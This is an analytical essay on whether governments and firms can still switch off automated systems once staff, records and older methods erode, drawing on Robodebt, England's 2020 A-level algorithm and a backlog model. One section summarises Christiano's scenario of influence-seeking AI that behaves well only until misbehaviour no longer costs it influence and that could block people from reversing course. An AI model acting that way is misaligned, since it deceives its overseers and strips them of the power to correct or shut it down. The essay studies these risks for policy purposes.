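# Whether switching off an automated system depends on people who can still do the work

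## The argument that past reversals depended on people who could still do the work

An automated system is software that does work people would otherwise do, or that makes or largely settles decisions they would otherwise make. Some rely on machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data, while others follow rules that a programmer wrote. Governments use them to look for benefit fraud, predict crime and flag children who may be at risk, and companies use them in hiring. In Arkansas, a program called RUGS set how many hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes.

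RUGS cut those hours sharply for many people with chronic disabilities, and nobody in the state government could explain to one of them why. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how recipients and their lawyers campaigned, the press covered the story, a state court ruled against the program, and Arkansas abandoned it three years after the first complaints. That was a withdrawal, or reversal, meaning a decision to stop using an automated system.

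Researchers who collect such cases often use a broader definition. Johnson and colleagues study what they call algorithm abandonment, which includes decisions never to build a system at all. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) counted 61 government systems that officials had paused, cancelled or banned, 31 of them after they had gone into use. The narrower term suits a question about control because a system that nobody has used has displaced nobody, so cancelling it reveals little about whether people can take work back from a machine. Withdrawals in the narrow sense include Robodebt, an Australian scheme for claiming back welfare payments, and the algorithm that assigned A-level grades to British school-leavers during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Redden and Grant count as cancelled in *Learning from cancelled systems*.

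### Gradual loss of control and its critics

Withdrawals of automated systems bear on a dispute about where AI is heading. Gradual loss of control is the claim that people could lose the power to direct AI systems by delegating to them little by little, without a sudden takeover. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), made an early version of this claim in *What failure looks like* (2019).

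Christiano starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it advances measurable goals much faster than goals that call for understanding. People therefore give the machines proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they really want. Under strong enough optimisation, the proxy improves but the aim is not achieved. For example, complaints about the police fall because an automated system suppresses them, or company profits rise because customers are manipulated.

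For a while people notice and correct these failures. Then the arrangement grows too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand the correcting to machines as well, which pursue further proxies. Christiano doubts there will be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since many people will be getting richer. A state that slows down will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

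The essay's other half concerns AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Training selects whatever performs well, and such a system would perform well because doing so would win it wider use. It would stay useful for as long as misbehaviour would reduce its influence. Christiano expects that society would eventually reach a point at which it could not recover from many automated systems failing together, and good behaviour would then no longer serve the system's ends. He finds it hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a failure without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on machines, which he says might itself be very expensive.

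In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take work back from AI systems. First, there may be nobody else to give the work to, or at least nobody comparably efficient, which would make opting out a hard coordination problem. Second, AI systems that are collectively more powerful than humanity could prevent the change, perhaps before people were sure anything was wrong. He compared the slow version of this to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever comes of them, and cannot work out whom to hold responsible.

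Kulveit and colleagues (2025) later extended the idea to economies, states and culture in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also broadens it, separating control over AI systems from control over the things people care about, and allows that people might keep the second without directly controlling the machines. The dispute over withdrawals is mostly about control of the machines, meaning whether people who want one stopped can get it stopped.

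Critics think these accounts leave out how people would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that limits the damage, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects resistance, organised conflict and some reversals. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes labelled very rough, Davidson (2025) argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond as it emerges. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a future in which control stays mainly with people and organisations, and controlling AI takes up a growing share of people's jobs. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that the techniques organisations already use with human agents should work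 on artificial ones.

Withdrawn algorithms are useful evidence for this side because in each case the objectors won. Jedlička's own examples, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023, are mostly of protest, which can fail. In a withdrawal, somebody noticed the harm, somebody with authority agreed, and the system was switched off. If that has happened dozens of times in several countries, a critic can fairly ask why anyone should expect it to stop happening.

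### The four premises

The first point in reply to the critics is that withdrawing an automated system can require people to do its work. One person whose care RUGS had cut wrote to ask the state to turn the program off and go back to assessment by a human being. The state could turn the program off just by deciding to, but it would need assessors to go back to human assessment.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the general point in terms of dependence. An organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical access to shut a system down, and still find that it cannot reasonably do so because it has no workable alternative. They list six things that affect people's ability to intervene. Four concern the act of stopping: people must be able to locate the harmful process, observe it, have authority over it and isolate it. The others are how far important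 functions depend on the system, and whether an independent fallback exists. The argument about past reversals takes the four for granted and concentrates on dependence and fallback. It has four premises:

1. An essential function can be taken from a machine only if something else can perform it.
2. Past withdrawals met this condition because staff, records or older methods survived.
3. Heavier reliance on AI wears these away.
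4. Later reversals will therefore cost more, or become impossible.

An essential function, such as paying wages, is one that an organisation cannot suspend for long without serious harm. The staff, records and older methods provide fallback capacity, which is the ability to carry on a function at an acceptable level without the automated system.

Someone who accepts all four premises can also accept everything the critics report about the past. The disagreement is about whether past withdrawals predict future ones. If withdrawals succeeded while experienced staff were still employed, the record comes from a period when many people could still do the work, and it may be a poor guide to a period when few can.

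The claim that something else must perform an essential function when a system is switched off sounds like a truism. Its importance depends on how many functions are essential, because it doesn't apply to those that can simply stop. Evidence against it would be a case in which an organisation withdrew a system from a function that people had already classed as essential, put nothing in its place, and saw no serious harm follow. If the function were classed only afterwards, a defender of the argument could relabel any awkward case as inessential, and no evidence could count against the claim. The replacement doesn't have to be human. It could be an older program or a different AI system, which matters because Davidson expects people to use powerful AI in dealing with gradual problems.

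Documents can often show whether staff, records or older methods survived in past cases. It is harder to show that officials could reverse course because these survived. Redden and colleagues classify the influences on each cancellation, such as protest, press investigations, legal action and officials' own doubts about whether the system worked. Those influences explain why officials wanted to stop, but not how they were able to. To support the premise, an investigator would need evidence that the decision depended on the fallback, such as minutes in which officials first settled who would take over, or an agency that kept running a discredited program because nobody else could do its job. The premise would be weaker if agencies had withdrawn systems from essential functions long after the old staff and files had gone, and had built a replacement from nothing in an acceptable time.

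The third premise, that heavier reliance reduces fallback capacity, is a claim about both a trend and its cause. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list a version of it among the risks of AI. They call it enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki regard the loss as avoidable, since organisations can retain expertise, keep independent backups and test their procedures for switching over.

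Measurement could decide much of this. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay mainly about chemical plants, proposes asking whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, in the current week. Plants would hold drills with the AI switched off, time how long operators took to bring a unit safely under manual control, and count their errors. The premise would gain support if the same plants did worse in these drills as they used more AI, and budget cuts or retirements did not explain the decline. Steady results over many years of heavy AI use would count against it. The essay acknowledges that no sector-wide study has yet measured the effect in petrochemicals, where AI mostly advises operators or adjusts settings on top of older control and safety equipment.

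### Costlier, or impossible

The fourth premise is also the conclusion drawn from the other three. It combines the claim that later reversals will be harder with the much stronger claim that some will become impossible.

Cost here means reversal cost, which is everything lost or spent in a withdrawal, including the service people go without while an organisation makes other arrangements. Beyond the first three premises, even the weak conclusion assumes that no cheap substitute appears and that organisations do not rebuild their fallback before they need it. The natural test is to compare withdrawals from similar functions where organisations relied on the system to different degrees. The weak conclusion gains support if an agency that has used a system for ten years and let its caseworkers go loses and spends far more in leaving than one that has used it for two years and kept them. Reversal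 costs that stay flat or fall as reliance deepens would undermine it.

The strong conclusion needs a good deal more support. Let *T* be the time a function can lapse before serious harm sets in, and let *R* be the rebuilding time, which is how long an organisation needs to restore its lost fallback capacity to an acceptable level. The organisation can safely switch the system off today if *R* is no longer than *T*, but not otherwise. For an employer that can delay wages for two weeks but would need six months to recruit and train payroll staff, switching off its payroll software at once would be reckless. The employer could still withdraw, slowly and at some expense, by leaving the software running for those six months and then switching it off.

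A long rebuilding time makes a reversal impossible only if something also prevents people from rebuilding gradually while the system runs. The system might be too dangerous to leave running in the meantime. The knowledge needed to train replacements might be lost, with no practical way to recover it. Or the AI systems might themselves prevent the change, as Christiano fears, though that possibility depends on claims about the aims and power of AI that are not among the four premises.

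"Impossible" can also mean, more loosely, that people could reverse course but nobody is willing to accept the disadvantages of doing so. Christiano's worry about coordination is an example. A country that gave up an efficient system alone might fall behind rivals that kept theirs, so each might keep a system that all of them would prefer to give up. Evidence for this would be governments that acknowledge a system's harm and could replace it, but keep it for fear of competitors. An agreement among rivals to give up such systems together would be evidence against it.

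Sienicki and Sienicki require anyone who claims that a change is irreversible to identify the mechanism that removes the realistic alternatives. People's failure to restore something for a certain time does not show that they never will. A single completed withdrawal from a deeply automated essential function would be evidence against the strong conclusion for functions of that kind. The weak conclusion would still stand if that withdrawal had been harder than earlier ones.

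## What fallback capacity consists of and how to measure it

How disruptive it is to switch off an automated system depends on what the organisation can still do the next day. To check whether it has fallback capacity, an investigator needs to know which function it could continue, without which system, at what level and for how long. "Our staff could take over" specifies none of these. A trial could refute a more specific statement, such as "Our staff could decide 80% of new disability claims within six weeks, for a year, without the assessment program."

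Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, do something similar for a narrower ability, people's capacity to catch errors when an automated checker stops working. They propose that an organisation specify the error people must detect, work out what evidence remains without the checker, and ask whether existing expertise and training already under way will last until help arrives. Most of this also applies to doing the work itself.

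### Six parts

The US government plans for interruptions of many kinds. *Continuity Planning Framework for the Federal Executive Branch* (2024), a directive for federal agencies, groups what an essential function needs under staff and organisation, equipment and systems, information and data, and sites. Withdrawing an automated system calls for a slightly different list, because software can take over a task while the staff, the building and the equipment all stay where they were. Fallback capacity has six parts:

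- enough people for the volume of work
- current skill at doing it without the system
- records that people can read without the system
- working tools and premises
- written procedures
- legal authority to decide

An organisation needs all six, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. If the work requires a terminal, 200 caseworkers with 50 terminals can do only as much as 50 caseworkers.

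A headcount is the easiest thing to measure, but it can mislead. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by about 60% and its list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 32%. Each area chair therefore had more papers to handle, even though there were more reviewers per paper. An agency that counts all its case staff together could likewise miss a shortage of the few people who can settle disputed cases.

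People who would take over from an automated system need to keep their skills current. US rules require reactor operators to take an operating test every year and, to keep an active licence, to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A benefits office could similarly have each caseworker decide a few cases a month without the program, then check the speed and accuracy of the results.

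The checks must take place with the system off. In an illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. These figures come from a model, but they show that a good score with the tool reveals little about performance without it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests tracking both assisted output and unaided performance over time. If the first rises while the second falls, fallback capacity is eroding.

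Training that has yet to take effect doesn't count either. Gan and Gan define future capacity as what remains of today's capacity plus practice and training that have newly taken effect. Suppose an organisation loses a tenth of its skill each month and new training takes four months to take effect. To have at least 1 unit of skill throughout, it must start with 1.372 units, which shrink to 1 after three monthly losses. If it starts with less, a promise to retrain people when the need arises won't make up the shortfall.

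Staff also need the legal authority to do the work, which is easy to forget because keeping it in place costs nothing while the system runs. A caseworker who knows the rules and has the file may still be unable to issue a decision if the agency has abolished the post that holds the power to do so. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* covers this under staff and organisation, with orders of succession, which set out who takes over a post, and delegations of authority.

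### Oversight, stop buttons and spare copies

Organisations often have other safeguards that can be mistaken for fallback capacity. The most common is human oversight, in which people check, approve or override a running system's outputs. Overseeing is usually much faster than doing the work. Suppose one person can approve 200 recommendations a week but decide only 25 cases from scratch. An office that handles 10,000 cases a week would need 50 overseers, but without the system those 50 could decide only 1,250 cases a week, or one in eight. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how these people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify their competence for periods when the AI is unavailable.

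The Act also requires that people be able to interrupt such systems with a "stop" button or something similar. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) begins its study of such powers with the red button beside an escalator. A stopped escalator can still be used as a staircase, so it provides its own fallback. But if someone stops payroll software, nobody gets paid unless there is another way to run payroll.

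A spare copy of the same software protects against a failed disk or a power cut. It's no help in a withdrawal, because the copy has whatever fault led people to switch off the original. Renting the same AI model through a second supplier has the same weakness.

Going back to an earlier version is more useful, provided that a recent update introduced the fault. Microsoft's responsible AI standard, which Perez reviews, calls for developers to describe a rollback plan and how long the rollback would take to reach every user. But if people object to the system's whole approach, the same objection will apply to the earlier version.

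An older program of a different kind can be a real fallback. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) imagines a financial firm that replaces a fixed set of rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. The firm can go back to the rules program if it has kept it in working order. If it has scrapped the program and has no other substitute, it loses the service when it loses the model. The test for any proposed substitute is whether the reason for withdrawing the system would also apply to the substitute.

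### Stopping, replacing and undoing

Withdrawing an automated system has up to three parts, which need different resources. Stopping means no longer using the system, replacing means doing its work another way, and undoing means correcting its past decisions.

Stopping an automated system takes access and authority. If a program runs on an agency's own computers, instructing one administrator may be enough. AI agents, which use other software to send messages or place orders, are harder to stop. Perez lists six places where someone might halt one: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Different firms often control these places, and work may continue in one after it is halted in another.

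Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but never came, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The argument about past reversals starts from cases in which stopping succeeded, and these may be unusual.

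Fallback capacity matters when a system's work has to be replaced. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, observes that refusing a system preserves people's agency only if they can still act afterwards, and that an opt-out leading to delay or worse service is no real choice. *AI Debris*, a 2026 paper on failed AI systems, warns that organisations may lack skilled staff and unwritten knowledge once a system is gone, and may have less confidence in human decisions than they had before. Organisations often assume that the old abilities will return.

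Undoing an automated system's decisions requires a record of what it decided and the information it used, people to decide again, and often money for compensation. Perez points out that stopping a system does not recall messages already sent, reverse payments or restore altered records, and that cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators need. An agency that deletes a discredited program as soon as it stops using it could therefore make it harder to find the people it harmed.

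Some withdrawals need only one or two of these. An agency that stops a program whose function was dispensable doesn't need to replace it, but may still spend years undoing its decisions. When an agency has to both replace a program and undo its decisions, it must divide its staff between the two tasks, because the people who can decide new cases are usually the ones who can reconsider old ones.

### Coverage and backlog

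Simple arithmetic shows whether a workforce could keep up. Let *N* be the number of staff, *q* the throughput of each (the number of cases a person completes in a week) and *D* the number of new cases that arrive each week. Coverage, *C*, is the share of demand that the staff can meet:

*C* = *N* × *q* / *D*

If coverage is below 100%, the backlog grows each week by the shortfall, *D* − *N* × *q*. After *t* weeks, it is *t* × (*D* − *N* × *q*).

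A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 cases a week. When it withdraws its automated system, its 200 trained staff can each decide 25 cases a week by hand, or 5,000 in total. Coverage is therefore 50%, and the backlog grows by 5,000 cases a week, reaching 60,000 after 12 weeks. If the office takes cases in order, someone who applies then will wait another 12 weeks while staff clear the cases ahead. If waits of more than four weeks cause serious harm, the harm begins with people who apply after the fourth week, even though the office is still deciding 5,000 cases a week.

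At this point the office hires 200 recruits, who work at half speed, and assigns a fifth of its trained staff to teach them. The 160 trained staff still on cases complete 4,000 a week and the recruits complete 2,500, for a total of 6,500. The workforce has doubled, but output has risen by only 30% and the backlog still grows by 3,500 cases a week. If each recruit completed fewer than five cases a week, hiring would reduce output at first, because the 40 staff who teach would otherwise complete 1,000.

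| Staff of the invented office | Weekly output | Coverage | Weekly change in backlog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 trained | 5,000 | 50% | +5,000 |
| 160 trained on cases, 40 teaching, 200 recruits | 6,500 | 65% | +3,500 |
| 400 trained | 10,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 480 trained | 12,000 | 120% | −2,000 |

If the training lasts 12 weeks, the backlog reaches 102,000 by the end. All 400 staff can then work at full speed and match demand exactly, so the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink. With another 80 trained people, the office would clear it in 51 weeks.

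The backlog grows faster if staff must also reconsider the system's past decisions. If the office had to reconsider 30,000 of them during the first 12 weeks, and each took as long as a new case, the work would occupy 100 of the 200 trained staff full time. Coverage of new cases would drop to 25%, and the backlog after 12 weeks would be 90,000.

The formula treats every case and every worker as average. It also leaves out staff departures and the time staff spend answering calls about late cases. The least certain number is usually *q*, because an office that has used a system for ten years may not know how many cases its staff can decide by hand unless it has tried.

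### Missing records, unreadable records and too many calls

An office whose caseworkers know the rules thoroughly still has no fallback capacity if its files exist only inside the program, because with the program off they could process almost no cases. The office might regain some capacity by asking claimants to send their documents again, but this would take time and would fail for anyone who had kept nothing. It could largely avoid the problem if it were able to switch off the part of the software that makes decisions and keep the part that stores files. A careful buyer would insist on that separation, or on regular exports that other software can open.

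An office might instead have a complete archive but nobody who understands it. The files contain codes whose meaning has changed over the years, and refer to exceptions that people used to explain to one another aloud. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how firms that replace people with AI can maintain their throughput while losing the ability to recover from failures, as fewer people understand the history of the systems the firms depend on. This office has no fallback capacity today either, though its archive should shorten the rebuilding time. An inexpensive way to measure what staff still understand would be to give them a few dozen old files and ask them to explain each decision.

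A function can also outgrow any workforce that might perform it, as telephone switching did in the United States. In early exchanges, operators, nearly all of them young women, connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. At peak times an operator who took callers' requests might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, according to a 1947 account cited in Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion possible connections. AT&T, which ran most of the network, therefore found that its need for operators grew faster than the network did. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that providing universal service with manual switching would eventually have required almost all the young women in American cities.

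AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, when it had 115,000 operators, and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. AT&T's *Evolution of the Switchboard* (1965), a talk to the company's directors, estimated that connecting every call by hand would by then have taken about a million operators at the 1919 ratio of operators to telephones. The company had a little over 175,000, who mostly handled long-distance calls and enquiries. Even if all of them had returned to manual switching, AT&T would have had only about 17.5% of the operators it needed, and most of the local switchboards were gone. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) puts the number of operators at 40,000 in 1984 and at 1,460 in the telecommunications industry at the time of writing.

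The figure of one million is a rough estimate from a company explaining its own investments. It may be too low if hand switching needed more operators per telephone as the network grew. It could also be too high, because the speaker conceded that AT&T could never have sold such a service at the price it would have had to charge, so fewer people would have made calls. Nobody tried to return to hand switching, so we don't know what would have happened. Still, the case shows that coverage can collapse even when staff keep all their skills. If the hypothetical benefits office kept all 200 staff fully practiced while automation let its caseload grow from 10,000 to 100,000 a week, coverage would fall from 50% to 5%.

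People could still have withdrawn a faulty automatic exchange by installing a different one, or kept a manual service for hospitals and the police. So even when volume has grown too large for people to handle all of it, withdrawing the system may still be possible. The source of the volume also matters. Callers would have wanted their calls connected even with the machines off. But Robodebt's caseload grew because the government decided to pursue more debts, and a government can drop that kind of work when it drops the system.

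### Who decides what is good enough

Everything so far depends on an acceptable level of service, which can't be calculated. Suppose that 4,000 of the invented office's 10,000 weekly cases are urgent, and that its 200 trained staff can decide all of those and 1,000 others. People who disagree about whether the remaining 5,000 can wait for months will also disagree about whether the office has fallback capacity.

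The automated system's speed is a poor standard, since people may be switching the system off because many of its fast decisions were wrong. The level has to include accuracy as well as speed, or staff could reach 100% coverage by approving everything. Someone also has to decide how many false alarms to accept, because reviewers with the same skill catch more errors when they are allowed to wrongly flag more sound work. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers who have lost their automated checker catch 21.5% of errors if they may wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they may wrongly flag 20%.

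British financial regulators require firms to identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption that would be tolerable, and stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. Shelby would extend these tolerances to correctness, because an AI model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. He calls a dependency on AI "degradable" if the firm could revert to a reduced or manual service within the tolerance, and "irreducible" if nothing could take over. Whether a fallback call centre makes a dependency degradable can therefore depend on how strict the tolerance is.

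Under that regime the firm proposes the level and the regulator supervises. There is good reason not to leave the level to the organisation alone. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption. With the best automated checker in their model, this adds about 15% to the lowest cost the organisation could otherwise achieve, even when it bears all the harm from its own mistakes. An organisation that simply minimises its expected costs would therefore not keep that much skill. For a public service, the people who would go without wages or care have a stronger claim to set the minimum, through a legislature or a regulator, than the managers who would save money by lowering it.

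Whoever sets the required level of fallback capacity should do so before anyone is considering withdrawing the system. Otherwise an agency can call any fallback inadequate to justify keeping its system, or adequate to look prepared. A number fixed in advance also makes gradual cuts visible. Shelby describes a firm with an AI assistant for customer enquiries and a staffed call centre that could take over. He warns that the firm will be tempted to shrink the call centre below the size needed to do so.

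## Two withdrawals in which people took over: A-level grades and Australian welfare debts

In August 2020 officials in England abandoned an algorithm for grading students, four days after publishing its results. Teachers supplied the grades instead, which students needed within days. In November 2019 the Australian government halted the practice at the centre of Robodebt, its scheme for claiming back welfare payments. Officials then mostly went through old files to find debts that the government should never have claimed. Because people took over in both cases, both seem to support the claim that past withdrawals worked because staff, records or older methods survived, though the work they took over was very different.

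### Teachers' grades and rankings in the algorithm

Students in England usually take GCSEs at 16 and A-levels at 18, and most university offers depend on A-level grades. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. Roger Taylor, chair of the exams regulator Ofqual, later told MPs that Ofqual's first choice had been to hold exams with social distancing, its second to delay them, and its third to use some form of calculated grade, as FE Week reported in *Ofqual*.

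The government wanted grades to follow much the same distribution as in earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the regulator tried to achieve this. Ofqual asked schools and colleges to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students within each grade. It was still considering how to use this information when it asked for it. By early June, schools had sent the exam boards more than 5 million grades and rankings.

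Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of students more than the grades teachers estimated. Earlier research had found that about half of teachers' estimates were accurate, a third too generous and a sixth too harsh. Yet the estimates correlated strongly with actual results (0.76 to 0.85). A teacher who overestimates every student by one grade can still put them all in the right order.

For most classes, therefore, the algorithm took the order of students from their teachers and the grades from the school's history. It worked in three steps:

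1. Calculate what share of the school's students had reached each grade in that subject over the previous three years.
2. Adjust those shares if this year's students had better or worse GCSE results than their predecessors, using national data on how GCSE results relate to A-level grades.
3. Hand out grades down the teachers' ranking until each grade's share ran out.

In Ofqual's example, 89 students at a school had taken a subject over three years. Six got an A\*, the top grade, 11 an A, 21 a B, 28 a C, 13 a D and six an E, and four failed. If 30 students with similar GCSE results took the subject in 2020, they would get about two A\*s, four As, seven Bs, nine Cs, five Ds, two Es and one fail, before some national fine-tuning. If their teachers had submitted five A\*s, three of those students would drop to an A. The student ranked last would probably fail, whatever grade the school had submitted.

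The grades teachers submitted counted only where a school had too few students in a subject for statistics to be reliable. Students in the smallest groups received their teachers' grades, and those in somewhat larger groups received a blend of teachers' grades and statistical results. About 69% of schools and colleges had a very small group in A-level music, compared with only 9% in mathematics.

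### A substitute already on file

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers 718,276 entries, each representing one student in one subject. The algorithm had lowered the teachers' grade in 39.1% of entries, left it unchanged in 58.7% and raised it in 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but about two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered.

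On 17 August Ofqual gave way and let students receive the grade their teachers had submitted, or the algorithm's grade where that was higher. The final grade matched the teachers' in 97.8% of A-level entries. The exam boards also updated the GCSE results, which covered about 4.8 million entries, and published them on schedule on 20 August.

The teachers' grades allowed Ofqual to carry out all three parts of the withdrawal at once: stop using the algorithm, replace it for the GCSE results still to come, and undo the A-level results it had already issued. No teacher had to assess anyone again, because the exam boards had already had the grades on file for two months.

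The announcements suggest that the decision depended, at least in part, on having those grades. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020), Taylor presented the end of the algorithm and the move to teachers' grades as a single decision. The alternative was to let schools appeal against wrong results one by one, which he said had burdened teachers who needed to prepare for the new term and had left students uncertain. The government likewise argued in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020) that there was more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Officials were thus comparing remedies, and a complete set of grades that they could issue immediately had an obvious advantage over thousands of appeals. This is better evidence that the decision depended on the grades than the mere existence of a substitute, but it doesn't show what officials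 would have done without one.

The fallback was teachers' judgements, which were available because the automated system had needed them as an input. Exams, the older method, played no part in the switch because nobody could have set, sat and marked them in the second half of August.

The teachers were also used to judging their students' grades. Ofqual surveyed more than 850 teaching staff and interviewed over 50. Class teachers rated their confidence in their grades in the 80s out of 100 on average, and some schools already predicted grades routinely and checked how accurate they had been. The algorithm graded students in only one summer, so teachers had no time to lose this skill. The case therefore shows how easily people can take back work they have only just handed over, but it is weak evidence about a system that has done the work for ten years.

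### What the switch cost

The main drawback was grade inflation, which Ofqual had expected. Before results day, it disclosed that teachers' grades were around 12 percentage points above the previous year's results at A-level and 9 points above at GCSE (Dickens, *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year*). It had calculated that using teachers' grades unadjusted would raise the share of A\*s at A-level from 7.7% to 13.9%. Most of the teachers it interviewed had graded students on how they would do on a good day, although every year some students have a bad day in the exam.

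The final results confirmed this. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, whereas it would have risen by 2.4 points under the algorithm.

The inflation was uneven as well. The share of grades at A or above rose by 17.1 points at independent schools and 9.7 points at sixth-form colleges, and by 22.1 points in music but 9.0 in mathematics. Part of the gap between types of school arises because some have more students near the top grades to begin with. But some schools had also given teachers the school's past results as a starting point, or pulled their grades back towards those results afterwards, while others had not. Removing such differences between schools had been one of the main reasons for having an algorithm. Students whose schools had graded strictly now competed with students whose schools had graded generously. Ofqual's guidance, *Changes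 to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), allowed schools to appeal only over administrative errors, such as mixing up two students with similar names.

The switch also caused problems for universities. Some students who had missed the conditions of their offers on 13 August met them on 17 August, when they might already have accepted a place elsewhere. The government said it intended to lift its temporary limits on student numbers and expected universities to honour the offers of all students who had met their conditions. It also set up a taskforce under the universities minister and began working with universities to create extra places. Some vocational results were delayed too, because a few awarding bodies that had used similar statistical methods had to recalculate.

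This makes it hard to say whether England had fallback capacity. In the spring, Ofqual judged that unadjusted teachers' grades would undermine confidence in the results, but in August it issued those same grades. The standard officials would accept had changed. If Ofqual had fixed its standard in May and kept to it, its only available fallback would have failed to meet it. Officials who badly want to be rid of a system may accept a substitute they once rejected, which makes withdrawal easier than a strict assessment of fallback capacity would suggest.

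### If the algorithm had used only past results

A school's past results can indicate how many students will get an A, but not which ones. Without input from teachers, an algorithm would have needed another way to rank students, such as their GCSE results. If Ofqual had built such an algorithm and never asked schools for anything, it would have had no other grades to switch to on 17 August.

The grades could have come from exams that Ofqual had already planned for the autumn, but those results would have been too late for university courses starting that same autumn.

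It could also have asked teachers for grades at that point. The original exercise took about two months, from 3 April to early June, with schools closed to most students. A repeat might have been faster, since the mock exam marks and class tests that teachers relied on still existed. But the grades would probably have been worse. Ofqual had told schools not to disclose their judgements to students or parents, so that teachers could make them without undue pressure. By late August, every family would have known which grades their child needed and could have pressed teachers for them.

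Teachers already provide predicted grades for A-level students who apply to university, and universities could have admitted them more quickly by using those grades. The predictions tend to be optimistic, though, and they would not have helped GCSE students or school-leavers looking for work.

Without the stored grades, a withdrawal would probably still have been possible, but slower, rougher and incomplete for some weeks. It took four days because the grades were already stored. More basically, it depended on thousands of teachers who knew the students and had kept their marks. Without that knowledge too, the remaining choices would have been to keep the algorithm's results, with appeals, or to make everyone wait for exams.

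This is a judgement about what might have happened, and it can't be tested against other parts of the UK because none of them tried to manage without teachers either. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had separate regulators, but according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, all four based grades on some mix of teachers' predictions, rankings and earlier results.

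This example suggests that an organisation can keep the ability to fall back on people if its automated system requires a fresh human judgement on every case. Making those judgements keeps people in practice and leaves a record to return to. But this step reduces the labour saved, so an organisation that wants to cut costs will be tempted to remove it.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Services Australia, the agency that pays most Australian welfare benefits, had long compared the income people reported to it with the income employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could mean that the person had been overpaid. Michael Manthorpe, who investigated complaints about government agencies as Commonwealth Ombudsman, described the old procedure in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (2021). Staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk files a year. They asked the person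 for information and could require employers to supply it.

If neither produced an answer, staff could use income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office assessed income by the year. Averaging spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights it covered, which is accurate for someone with a steady wage but wrong for almost anyone else. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. His annual total is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight when spread over the year. He appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight he claimed for, and the agency calculates a debt that he doesn't owe.

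From 2015, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the agency set out to review every discrepancy since the 2010–11 financial year. In most cases it stopped collecting evidence itself and expected people to explain the discrepancy, eventually through an online system. If they gave no explanation or an incomplete one, it used averaging to fill in the missing information. Shortly before Christmas 2016 the agency was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ.

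The agency was thus opening about as many cases in a week as its staff had previously investigated in a year. This comparison exaggerates what the software achieved, because a notice only opened a case, while an investigation included finding out what the person had earned. Some of the growth also came before the software. In the scheme's first stage, which began in July 2015, staff dealt with about 100,000 discrepancies by hand, five times the old annual number. They could handle so many because they followed the procedure designed for the online system, and that procedure left out most of the investigating.

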